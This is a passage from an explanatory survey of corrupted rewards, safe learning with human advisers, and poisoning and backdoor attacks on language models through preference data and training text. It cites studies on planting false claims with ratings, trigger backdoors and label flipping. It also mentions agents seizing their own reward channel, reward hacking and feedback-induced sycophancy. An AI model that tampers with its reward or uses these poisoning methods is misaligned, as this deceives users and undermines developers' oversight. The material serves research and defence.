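| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, either observation could be the false one, but with decoupled feedback, both states give the same pair of rewards. That pair must be correct, because if it were wrong, both states would be corrupt, which the agent knows is impossible.

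If at most *q* states give corrupt observations, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, the uncorrupted observations form a majority and all agree. Everitt and colleagues judged that stories about human life and occasional careful evaluations by a supervisor could realistically meet this condition. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, since the human's action mostly reveals the value of states that the agent could soon reach.

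The argument depends on where the corruption is. A broken sensor distorts everything the agent observes from one place, and the agent can correct for it by observing from elsewhere. But if a hotel owner fools every reviewer about the same hotel, the agent gets the same wrong answer from every place it looks. Everitt and colleagues recognised that mistaken evaluations and irrational behaviour probably need different assumptions from faulty sensors.

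An attacker can also defeat the majority by creating new observation points. Suppose that *h* honest points and *q* corrupt ones cover a state. The condition *h* + *q* > 2*q* simplifies to *h* > *q*, so the attacker needs only *h* corrupt points to break it. A travel agent that compares seven review sites can tolerate three dishonest ones, but if a hotel owner sets up four more, the dishonest sites outnumber the honest ones seven to four. The theorem avoids this because its set of states is fixed and *q* is a true upper limit, whereas on the internet *q* could be as large as an attacker is willing to pay for.

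Safe states don't have this weakness, because what the agent observes in them is correct no matter how many other states give conflicting information. The designers then have to protect a few states instead of counting all the states that give false information. But the agent must also be able to tell when it is in a safe state, which brings back the open question about false information on the agent's own state.

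### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that can't cross-check its rewards can still avoid relying on a single one. A quantilising agent picks a random state from those whose observed reward exceeds some threshold, then stays there. In the easy environments described above, Everitt and colleagues proved that its average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(*q*/*N*))², where *N* is the number of states. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06. It rises to 0.36 at 4% and 0.75 at 25%, so an attacker who can add corrupt states weakens this defence too.

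They also tested the idea in a small grid with one corrupt tile, whose observed reward was 1 and true reward was 0. With four good tiles, Q-learning, a standard method, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.009. Quantilising agents averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With a single good tile, they averaged only 0.05 to 0.38, because good tiles no longer outnumbered the corrupt one.

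### When poisoning rewards is cheap

Everitt and colleagues asked what a learner can do about corruption from any source. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants the learner to follow a particular target policy. The attacker sees each state, action and reward and can change the reward before the learner receives it. An environment is attackable if the attacker can make any no-regret learner (one whose average regret falls to zero) follow the target policy in almost every episode, while the total size of the reward changes grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

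The attackability result covers linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. The attacker looks for new reward weights, within a size limit, that leave the rewards of the target policy's actions unchanged but make every alternative worse by some positive margin. The environment is attackable if and only if such weights exist, and a standard optimisation program can check whether they do.

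If the weights exist, the attacker has to alter a reward only when the learner departs from the target. A no-regret learner does this less and less often, so the learner's own efficiency reduces how often the attacker has to intervene.

A small example shows how an environment can make an attack harder. Suppose the target action has a feature value of 0.5, a better action has a value of 1, and the reward is the feature value times a shared weight of 0.8, giving rewards of 0.4 and 0.8. If the attacker keeps the target's reward at 0.4, the weight must stay at 0.8, so the better action still looks better. To succeed, the attacker would have to keep altering rewards in episode after episode. If each action had its own weight instead, the attacker could leave the target alone and cut the better action's reward to 0 whenever the learner tried it.

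Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the criterion on three simulated control tasks, using linear features learned from each environment. One target policy was to make a two-legged runner go backwards. They ran up to 20,000 episodes in each of 100 environments per category. Depending on the task and the measure of success, attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments that the criterion classed as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 95% of those it classed as robust.

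The criterion is useful because it separates the danger in an environment from the weakness of a particular learning method. But an environment classed as robust may still be vulnerable to an attacker who can alter a fixed share of rewards for as long as the agent runs. Each result also concerns only one target policy, so another harmful policy might still take little tampering to induce. The learned features varied between runs, so the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in the next. The theorem describes the linear approximation and may not hold for the original task.

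### Traps

An accurate reward can still arrive too late to prevent lasting loss. For example, a learner might face a machine with two buttons in one of two possible worlds. In the first, the left button earns 1 per round, while the right button wrecks the machine, a trap that leaves the reward at 0 forever. In the second, the buttons are swapped. With no other information, the learner presses the right button first with the same probability *p* in either world. Over *T* rounds, it can expect to lose at least *pT* in the first world and (1 − *p*)*T* in the second. One of these is at least *T*/2, so no learner can avoid lasting loss in both worlds.

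*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example of this kind to explain why most guarantees for reinforcement learning assume either that no traps exist or that the environment regularly resets. Without these assumptions, the usual methods are dangerous because, as Kosoy points out, learners with good guarantees across a wide range of environments tend to explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. The policy that Everitt and colleagues used to learn true rewards from decoupled feedback explores this way, walking at random until it has made every observation.

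### Delegating to an adviser

In Kosoy's alternative, the agent either acts or delegates to an adviser in each round. If it delegates, the adviser chooses an action, which takes effect as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent sees what the adviser did.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the adviser behaves. At regular intervals, it draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and plans the best policy for it. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it goes ahead. Otherwise it delegates to the adviser and learns from the adviser's choice. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

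In the two-button example, the agent has one hypothesis for each world, and a sound adviser would never press the wrong button in either. Neither button passes the check, so the agent delegates. The adviser presses left, the probability of the second hypothesis drops to zero, and the agent can then press left on its own.

The adviser must never take an action that enters a trap, and in every state it must have a probability greater than some ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The second condition can be very weak. If a machine has ten buttons and all are safe, an adviser who presses them at random meets it for any ε below 0.1, and the agent will still learn which button is best.

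Under these conditions, Kosoy proved a bound on regret that depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If it plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its average loss per step falls by a factor of ten, and the bound on the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The agent therefore asks for help in a smaller share of rounds as it plans further ahead. Uncertainty has a much larger effect, since 100 times as many hypotheses make the bound on regret more than 1,000 times larger.

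The agent treats anything the adviser might do as safe, so all its protection from traps comes from the adviser's first condition. Someone who tricks the adviser into pressing the wrong button wrecks the machine immediately. That press also eliminates every hypothesis in which the adviser avoids the button, and if the remaining hypotheses describe similar machines elsewhere, the agent may press the same button on those machines without asking.

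### Advisers who can become corrupt

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* weakens the requirements that an earlier version of Kosoy's theory placed on the adviser. The earlier version hid the reward from the agent and needed an adviser whose most likely action was always the best one. In the newer version, the agent sees the reward, and the adviser only has to avoid catastrophic actions and have some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. This version also includes corrupt states, in which neither the adviser nor the reward is reliable. The adviser, while still sound, must not take actions that lead to such a state, so the agent can treat corruption as another trap.

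The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit with which Kosoy was then affiliated, concluded in *New paper* (2019) that under these assumptions nobody ever tampers with the agent's reward or advice, and the agent is also protected from harmful changes to itself. Kosoy was more cautious, describing the requirement in a post as still unrealistic for humans. Kosoy also noted that an adviser who can avoid every catastrophe is no use for studying how AI might prevent catastrophes that people can't. MIRI mentions a later variant in which the agent can handle some catastrophes that the adviser alone could not.

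Another of Kosoy's posts, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, treats corrupted advisers more generally in delegative inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL), the version where only the adviser sees the reward. Each action has a number that measures the adviser's reluctance to take it, and the probability that the adviser takes the action falls exponentially as this number rises. An infinite value means the adviser would never take the action. The adviser can behave in any way in a corrupt state, as long as every path to that state includes an action with infinite reluctance. The agent avoids corrupt states by not taking actions that a sound adviser would never take.

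The post also covers partial corruption, where the adviser's judgement is off by a limited amount at each step. The adviser's extra reluctance on the way to the corrupt state must then outweigh the total error that follows. If the agent discounts the future over about 100 steps, an error of 0.01 per step adds up to about 1, so the path must have looked at least that much worse to the adviser than it really was. Under these conditions, the agent can still learn to do nearly as well as possible.

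This is a good answer to an agent that might manipulate its own adviser, but not to an attack from outside. Suppose a maintenance robot asks a night supervisor before opening a valve, and a caller persuades the supervisor that the pipe is empty. The robot did nothing to cause this, so it had no forbidden action to decline. The theorem requires every path to corruption to include such an action, so it doesn't apply here.

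### Pessimism and precedent

Later proposals call the adviser a mentor and have different requirements. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) described an agent that considers a countable set of possible worlds, which can include every world a computer program could simulate. The agent takes the most probable worlds until they cover a share β of its total belief, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst case, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

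Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For example, one possible world is identical to the real one until somebody opens a certain valve, after which the reward is zero forever. Until then, both worlds fit the evidence equally well. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering this possible world and sees no value in opening the valve. The probability that the agent is ever the first to open it is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of that world. If that prior is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the limit is 1%.

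The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, but it must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The theorem also holds if a stranger is inflating the rewards, as long as the agent's set of possible worlds includes one with that stranger in it. High rewards in the past are not evidence against the hypothesis that opening the valve ends them. The main drawback is the amount of computation required, since Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only for very simple sets of worlds.

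However, the theorem makes an exception for the mentor, who may cause the event. Once the mentor has opened the valve and the rewards have continued, the agent can rule out the doomed world and open the valve itself. An attacker who tricks the mentor into causing an event once therefore removes the protection for that event. Cohen and Hutter state that their agent will probably avoid a catastrophe only if we can trust the mentor not to cause it.

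They also argue informally that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose the agent is unsure whether its reward is the number typed on a keyboard or the operators' satisfaction. An ordinary learner might seize the keyboard to find out, while a pessimistic one would expect the worse of the two results. They don't claim that this settles the question, and the argument covers tampering by the agent, not by an outsider.

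### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) removed the reward channel from the problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. An attacker has no reward to corrupt, so the agent's safety depends entirely on the mentor.

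The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's answer to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. The extra risk is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of steps can still be almost guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Suppose a million situations are spread evenly along a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and it can't be inferred from the neighbouring sections. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong about 450,000 times. If *L*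 is 1, each mistake adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together the mistakes leave the agent a chance of about 1 in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent runs a standard learning method and also asks for help if the action it is about to take has no nearby precedent in the mentor's answers. For suitable classes, its extra risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both fall to zero over time, even if an adversary chooses every situation.

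The bounds guarantee little when situations have many features. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for one feature are about 100,000 questions and 0.01 extra risk. For ten features, they are about 720,000 questions and 0.52 extra risk.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extended the approach to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking for help falls to zero. However, the agent is guaranteed only to match its mentor. The agent in Kosoy's theory can do better than a mediocre adviser, though that theory covers only finitely many states.

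| Proposal | What the mentor must do | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Avoid every trap, and sometimes take the best long-term action | Nearly optimal reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follow some policy that the agent considers possible, and never cause the catastrophe that the agent is meant to avoid | At least the mentor's reward in the end, with few unprecedented events |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Keep to one learnable policy, show it truthfully, and act in ways that carry over to similar situations | Nearly the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe |
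| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same | Nearly the mentor's reward |

### A mentor who is deceived, impersonated or flooded

These theories barely cover the case of a mentor who sincerely gives a wrong answer because someone has deceived them. Kosoy has analysed the case in which the agent's own actions corrupt the adviser, but none of the proposals covers deception by an outsider. Plaut and colleagues allow a mentor who makes mistakes, but they measure the agent's regret against that mentor, so an agent that faithfully copies a deceived mentor's disastrous actions has no regret.

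None of them analyses impersonation either. The agent can always identify its mentor's answers, just as a robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can always identify its human. In the 2024 algorithm, an impostor's answer would do harm immediately, when the false action takes effect, and again later, because the agent records that action as a precedent. Whenever the learning method proposes the same action in a similar situation, the agent finds the precedent and doesn't ask the mentor. It never observes the risk it is taking, so it has no feedback that could reveal the mistake.

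Flooding is only partly understood, but better than the other two. An attacker might keep putting the agent in strange situations so that it exhausts its mentor with questions. The 2024 bound on questions limits this attack because it holds even when an adversary chooses the situations, but the bound grows with the distance between the most extreme situations. If every new situation is further out than all the earlier ones, the agent must ask every time. Cohen and Hutter assume that the reward never actually reaches zero, which stops their agent from deferring forever for lack of a worthwhile plan. An attacker who could hold the reward at zero might keep the agent asking.

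All of these models also assume that a supervisor's thousandth answer is as careful as the first. Real supervisors get tired and start approving requests without reading them, so flooding them with requests could make them easier to deceive. None of the bounds accounts for this effect.

Designers could instead put each question to several mentors and follow the majority. As with decoupled feedback, if attackers can deceive or impersonate up to *q* mentors, the agent needs more than 2*q* of them. For *q* = 2, that means five mentors, so the 100,000 questions in the one-feature example require 500,000 answers. The mentors' errors must also be independent, which they won't be if all five are looking at the same forged pressure reading.

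## Learning from users' ratings assumes that attackers are diluted

A public assistant can consult far more people than the five on a mentor panel. Its developer can ask millions of users to rate its answers, then use preference tuning to make highly rated answers more likely. Some users can be dishonest, as long as they are few enough that honest users dilute their influence.

### How a rating becomes an update

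Some services show a user two answers and ask which is better. Developers usually learn from these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) / (exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub>)). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if they are equal and about 90% if A's score is 2.2 higher.

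Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If many people have compared the same two answers, the best-fitting probability of choosing each answer is its share of the votes. Like the usual formula in value learning, the model allows for honest mistakes but not for someone who votes for the worse answer on purpose. Every vote also has the same weight, whoever cast it.

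Developers can use these choices to change the language model in several ways. One is to train a reward model to predict the scores, then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, multiplied by a number β, keeps the model close to its earlier version. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same ideal solution but needs no reward model. It raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

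Many chat services collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) can learn from these ratings. For a thumbs-up, it minimises 1 − σ(β × (*d* − *z*)), where *d* is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability when training began, *z* is the model's average drift on that prompt, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A thumbs-down reverses the sign inside σ. If β is 0.1 and there is no average drift, doubling the probability of a liked answer lowers the loss from 0.5 to about 0.483.

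### Three reasons for trusting user feedback

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, list three reasons why people considered this kind of training safe:

- Many users outweigh one, so pooling their ratings limits the influence of anyone who is biased or malicious.
- Preference tuning seemed to change a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse requests, but not what it knows.
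- Users can't write the model's answers. They can only rate what it produces.

Earlier attacks did little to weaken these reasons. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its 2016 launch after users taught it to post abuse, but those users could feed it their own words. In 2023, Wang and colleagues made a model's answers longer by reversing rankings in a preference dataset, but this was a change of style.

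### Dilution fails on rare topics

Suppose an assistant learns from a million ratings, and an attacker supplies 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. Spread evenly across all topics, these ratings would hardly matter. But the attacker uses them all on one question, such as which of two little-known password managers is safer. 200 honest users have also rated the answers to this question, with 180 preferring answer A and 20 preferring answer B, so the Bradley–Terry estimate is that 90% of people prefer A. When the attacker's 1,000 ratings for B are added, the estimate falls to 180/1,200, or 15%.

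The attacker needs only 161 votes to put B ahead, about 0.016% of all ratings. If honest people favour A by nine to one, they can outvote 1,000 false votes only on questions with more than 1,250 honest votes. A popular service has many such questions, but the attacker can choose one that few people ask.

Tuning can also turn a majority into near certainty. In the ideal solution for PPO and DPO, the odds between two answers are the model's earlier odds multiplied by the odds of the votes raised to the power 1/β. If β is 0.1 and the model was equally likely to give either answer, the honest votes alone would favour A by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1. After the attack, the 85% majority for B would favour B by about 34 million to 1. Real training stops long before this point, but a model trained on such a majority may still give the winning answer nearly every time.

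The example treats each question separately, but a model generalises. Honest votes about other password managers might therefore help to correct the answer, though false votes can also distort answers to similar questions. Either way, dilution works only if honest ratings outweigh false ones on every topic where a wrong answer would do harm, not just overall.

### What one ordinary user can plant

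Hilel and colleagues tested all three reasons with an attacker who can only write prompts and rate answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it chooses the false one. The model writes the false statement itself, so it doesn't matter that users can't write its answers. The random choice also increases the rating's effect on the model, because an answer the model already gives every time can hardly become more likely.

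The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 were poisoned to promote false claims about an invented animal. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users. Each test question paired a false statement with an ordinary answer, and the attack succeeded if the model gave the false statement the higher probability.

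| What the attacker can do | How often the model favours the false statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the attack) | About 5% |
| Write prompts and rate answers | 51% |
| The same, adding the question that other users would ask to each prompt | 65% |
| Write examples directly into the training data | 97% |

The model had never read about the animal, so these results are strong evidence that preference tuning can add claims as well as change style. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, hardly changed, going from 63.2% to 62.9% when the attacker could write training examples and staying around 60% when the attacker could only give ratings. A developer who checked only general ability would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

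Hilel and colleagues then tried false financial headlines, such as an emergency rise in interest rates, and varied the amount of ordinary data. They ran the training 240 times for each mixture.

| Ordinary examples | Success with no poisoned examples | Success with 1,000 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

Using five times as much ordinary data cut the poisoned share from a third to about 9%, but the attack's success rate fell by only 12 percentage points. Hilel and colleagues conclude that ordinary examples do little to protect the model. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the increase caused by the poison fell from 58 points to 41. The ordinary examples were also unrelated to the headlines. The experiment therefore resembles an attack on a rare topic that no honest user has voted on, and it doesn't measure how well honest ratings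 on the same question would protect the model.

In another test, the attacker promoted code that skips a check on the identity of the server it contacts, which could let someone intercept the data. After training on 5,000 examples, of which 2,000 (40%) were poisoned, the model favoured the insecure version 53% of the time, compared with at most 3% before. Hilel and colleagues describe a few hundred bad ratings as enough to shift a model's behaviour, but this test used many more.

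These experiments all used one small model and covered only two invented creatures, four headlines and one flaw in code. A poisoned share of 9% is far above the 0.1% in the password example. Commercial providers may have filters that would catch such an attack, since hundreds of similar ratings from one account are easy to spot. An attacker could respond by spreading the ratings over many accounts.

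A later version of *LLM Hypnosis*, listed for ICLR 2026, reports that the attack works with DPO as well as KTO, so the attack doesn't depend on one formula for learning from ratings.

### Favouring a false answer is not the same as giving it

The percentages in *LLM Hypnosis* come from comparing two prepared statements. A model can favour a false statement in such a comparison and still hardly ever write it. For example, if the false statement has a probability of one in a million and the true one has one in ten million, the model favours the false one, but users will almost never see either.

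*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested DPO training with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. A model from the Pythia family gave the poisoned answer the higher probability in 6.5% of pairs before training and 98.7% afterwards. For a Qwen model, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. But when the models generated text, the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. A possible reason is that DPO trains a model to raise one answer's probability relative to the other's, which can happen without the poisoned answer becoming likely.

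These figures come from different models and a different attack, so we can't use them to correct the Zephyr figures, but they suggest that a 97% success rate in a two-way comparison could mean a much lower rate in conversation. The later version of *LLM Hypnosis* adds tests in which the model writes freely. For these, Hilel and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth of its usual value to keep the model from collapsing. The settings behind the main results may therefore damage a model's writing even if its multiple-choice scores look normal.

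### A fixed number of poisoned documents

If a planted behaviour depends on a trigger, data from honest users can't easily dilute it, because they never use the trigger. We might therefore expect the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs to stay the same however much other data there is.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found this pattern in pretraining, when a language model learns from a huge collection of text. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

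The 13-billion-parameter models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for a 600-million-parameter model. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest models, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

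Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They found similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These attackers could write whole training examples, which a user with only a thumbs-up button can't do. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and more complex ones might need more data. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic safety training.

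A theoretical result seems to conflict with this. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preference pairs needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. The two results probably concern different attacks. In the proof, the attacker wants to impose a complete policy, so honest data can counteract the false pairs wherever it covers the same choices. A backdoor changes only what happens after the trigger. The password example lies between these cases, because the attacker must keep up with honest votes on one question but can ignore the rest of the million.

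### When clean data strengthens the poison

Extra clean data may even help an attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) describes several such cases. In one, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German.

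The researchers repeated the training with 100,000 extra lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. The trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so the extra steps were not the cause. Even training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, raised the rate to at most 4%.

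Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help training link German to the name Michael rather than to the task of listing numbers. The name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so either could explain the hidden influence of German. Training on those lists alone tends to link German to the task, and that link has no effect on ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the influence, which makes the name the better explanation.

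Their simple statistical model expresses this as a formula for the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*<sub>c</sub>))

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constant *a* describes how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task, and *c* describes the same for the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. Similarly, the experiment produced no German when general instructions replaced the clean lists.

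The effect also appears in data other than lists of numbers. When the researchers trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with a special prompt to do whatever passed the grading, 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned. This rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training set. In an image classifier, adding correctly labelled digits made a planted error about six times as common.

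Screening data one user at a time can miss a backdoor that forms only when the attacker's examples are combined with clean ones. A provider could train a test copy of the model on a suspicious user's examples, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by adding everyone else's data. The attacker wouldn't have to supply the clean examples, because honest users would.

Still, clean data doesn't always help the attacker. With 100,000 clean lists, the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned ones, and when the share of poisoned data was very low, adding more clean data weakened the effect again. The language model experiments fine-tuned two small models on written examples. Whether ratings can produce the same effect remains untested.

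### Reversing labels in collected data

Some attackers have more access than an ordinary user. A contractor who labels preference data, or a company that runs the training for others, could reverse the recorded choices. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) considers a dishonest training platform that reverses labels on one topic. The reward model then scores answers on that topic wrongly, much as in the password example.

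Which labels an attacker corrupts can matter as much as how many. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, planted a backdoor that made models give harmful answers. Their attacker first trained a model on clean data and used it to rank the 42,537 preference pairs by likely influence on training, then added a trigger to the top pairs and reversed their labels.

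Poisoning the top 0.5% of pairs (about 212) gave Llama 2 7B's answers an average harmfulness of 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Poisoning the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave an average of 2.26, and reaching 3.43 with random pairs required poisoning 4% of all pairs, eight times as many. Earlier research on PPO had also needed to poison about 4%.

The ranking depends heavily on the model. Llama's most influential pairs had almost no overlap with those of two other models, so an attacker without access to the model, or a very similar one, might lose most of this advantage. Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Even with well-chosen pairs, the attacker had to poison 25% of the data to match what random choice achieved with 50%. This is good evidence that dilution protects much better against attacks on a model's general behaviour than against backdoors. A lower β made the models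 easier to poison, because it let them move further from their earlier versions.

Yang, Xu and Lai explain why the effects of carefully chosen labels add up. They study a simple class of models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.8, the label pulls the weights towards that choice with a strength of 0.2, the remaining error. If an attacker reverses the label, it pulls the other way with a strength of 0.8, a total change of 1. At a probability of 0.99, the pulls are 0.01 and 0.99, and the total is again 1. Each reversal therefore shifts the training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever probability the model currently gives that choice.

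The attacker then has to find a small set of reversals whose shifts add up to the desired change. Finding the smallest set is very hard in general, but a greedy method can work well. In a test with 50 real comparisons, it found a set of seven reversals in about 0.14 milliseconds. The researchers had chosen a target that seven reversals could reach, so the test doesn't show that most targets are this easy. They also proved that no small set can produce a large change if the individual shifts are small and point in very different directions, so a diverse set of comparisons gives some protection. Other researchers are designing training methods to withstand reversed labels, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026).

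### Weak attacks at different stages

A language model usually learns from written example answers before it learns from preferences, and different people may supply the two kinds of data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an attacker poisoning one or both. In the first stage, the attacker replaced some of the 4,500 refusal examples with harmful answers to prompts containing a trigger. In the second, the attacker reversed preference labels on prompts with the same trigger.

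| Preference method | Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.5% | None | Success near zero |
| DPO | None | 2% | 100% success |
| DPO | 0.5% | 1% | Success near 100% |
| PPO | 2% | None | Success near zero |
| PPO | None | 5% | No meaningful success |
| PPO | 2% | 5% | The backdoor works |

Before preference tuning, poisoning 2% of the refusals (90 examples) gave the attacker a success rate of more than 90%. Clean preference tuning then reduced that rate almost to zero. But with PPO, adding poisoned preferences restored the backdoor, even though those preferences had no meaningful effect on their own. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the clean tuning had deactivated the backdoor without removing it.

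An agent that keeps learning passes through many such stages, so poisoned data that seems harmless at one stage could have a lasting effect that an attacker exploits at a later one. The experiments covered only two or three stages and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so it's unclear how long such an effect would last. A developer who limits the poisoned data in each batch should at least check the batches' combined effect.

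### Interfering while the agent learns

In the attacks on collected data, the attacker chooses which labels to reverse before training starts. When an agent learns from new comparisons as it acts, the attacker can respond to each one. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues) analyses an attacker who intercepts these comparisons before the agent receives them. The attacker leaves a comparison's result unchanged if the agent's behaviour fits the attacker's plan, and otherwise replaces it with a result drawn as if that behaviour were worthless.

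The attacker's altered comparisons make the target policy look best. Yang and colleagues proved that a standard learning method then ends up close to that policy. In their simulation, an agent on an 11 by 11 grid learned to move down when it should have learned to move right. The attacker had to intervene less often as the agent learned, which also happened in Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' work on poisoned rewards.

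The attacker in this result is not diluted, because they can alter any comparison. One user among millions has far less power, so the result is more relevant to a compromised rating system or a small service where one person supplies most of the feedback. The grid is also very different from a language model, although the proof covers a broader class of learners.

### No documented attack on a deployed model's ratings

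There seems to be no published case of someone using false ratings to plant behaviour in a deployed language model. The attack on Tay, a public chatbot, used messages rather than ratings. But ratings can have unwanted effects on deployed models. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that user feedback had unexpectedly helped make one of its models sycophantic, or too eager to please.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that these attacks fail. Providers say little about how they filter or weight ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether an attack would work. A successful attack might also go unnoticed, since it could change the model's answers on one narrow topic without lowering general test scores. Even if a provider noticed an unusual pattern of ratings, it might struggle to distinguish a coordinated campaign from a sincere opinion that many people share.

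However, real attackers may face obstacles that the experiments leave out. They must create enough accounts and get past any filters, and the provider may not use their ratings at all. A provider could measure these obstacles by having staff try to plant a harmless invented fact through ordinary accounts, then checking whether the model repeats it to other users after the next update.

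## Ratings from users who are strategic or influenced by the agent

Even if a provider blocks every fake account, genuine customers may exaggerate their ratings to pull the model towards their own tastes, and the model may learn to say whatever earns a good rating. Learning from ratings therefore assumes that people report what they really want and that the agent doesn't shape what they report.

### When exaggerating pays

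Suppose Ann and Ben rate lessons from an AI tutor. Ann cares only about worked examples, and Ben cares only about theory. A mixed lesson has 0.5 units of each, while an examples-only lesson has 0.75 units of examples and no theory. The developer wants the tutor to give the lesson with the highest total value, which is the mixed one. But Ann can rate lessons as if she disliked theory as much as she likes examples.

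| | Mixed lesson | Examples-only lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total when both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
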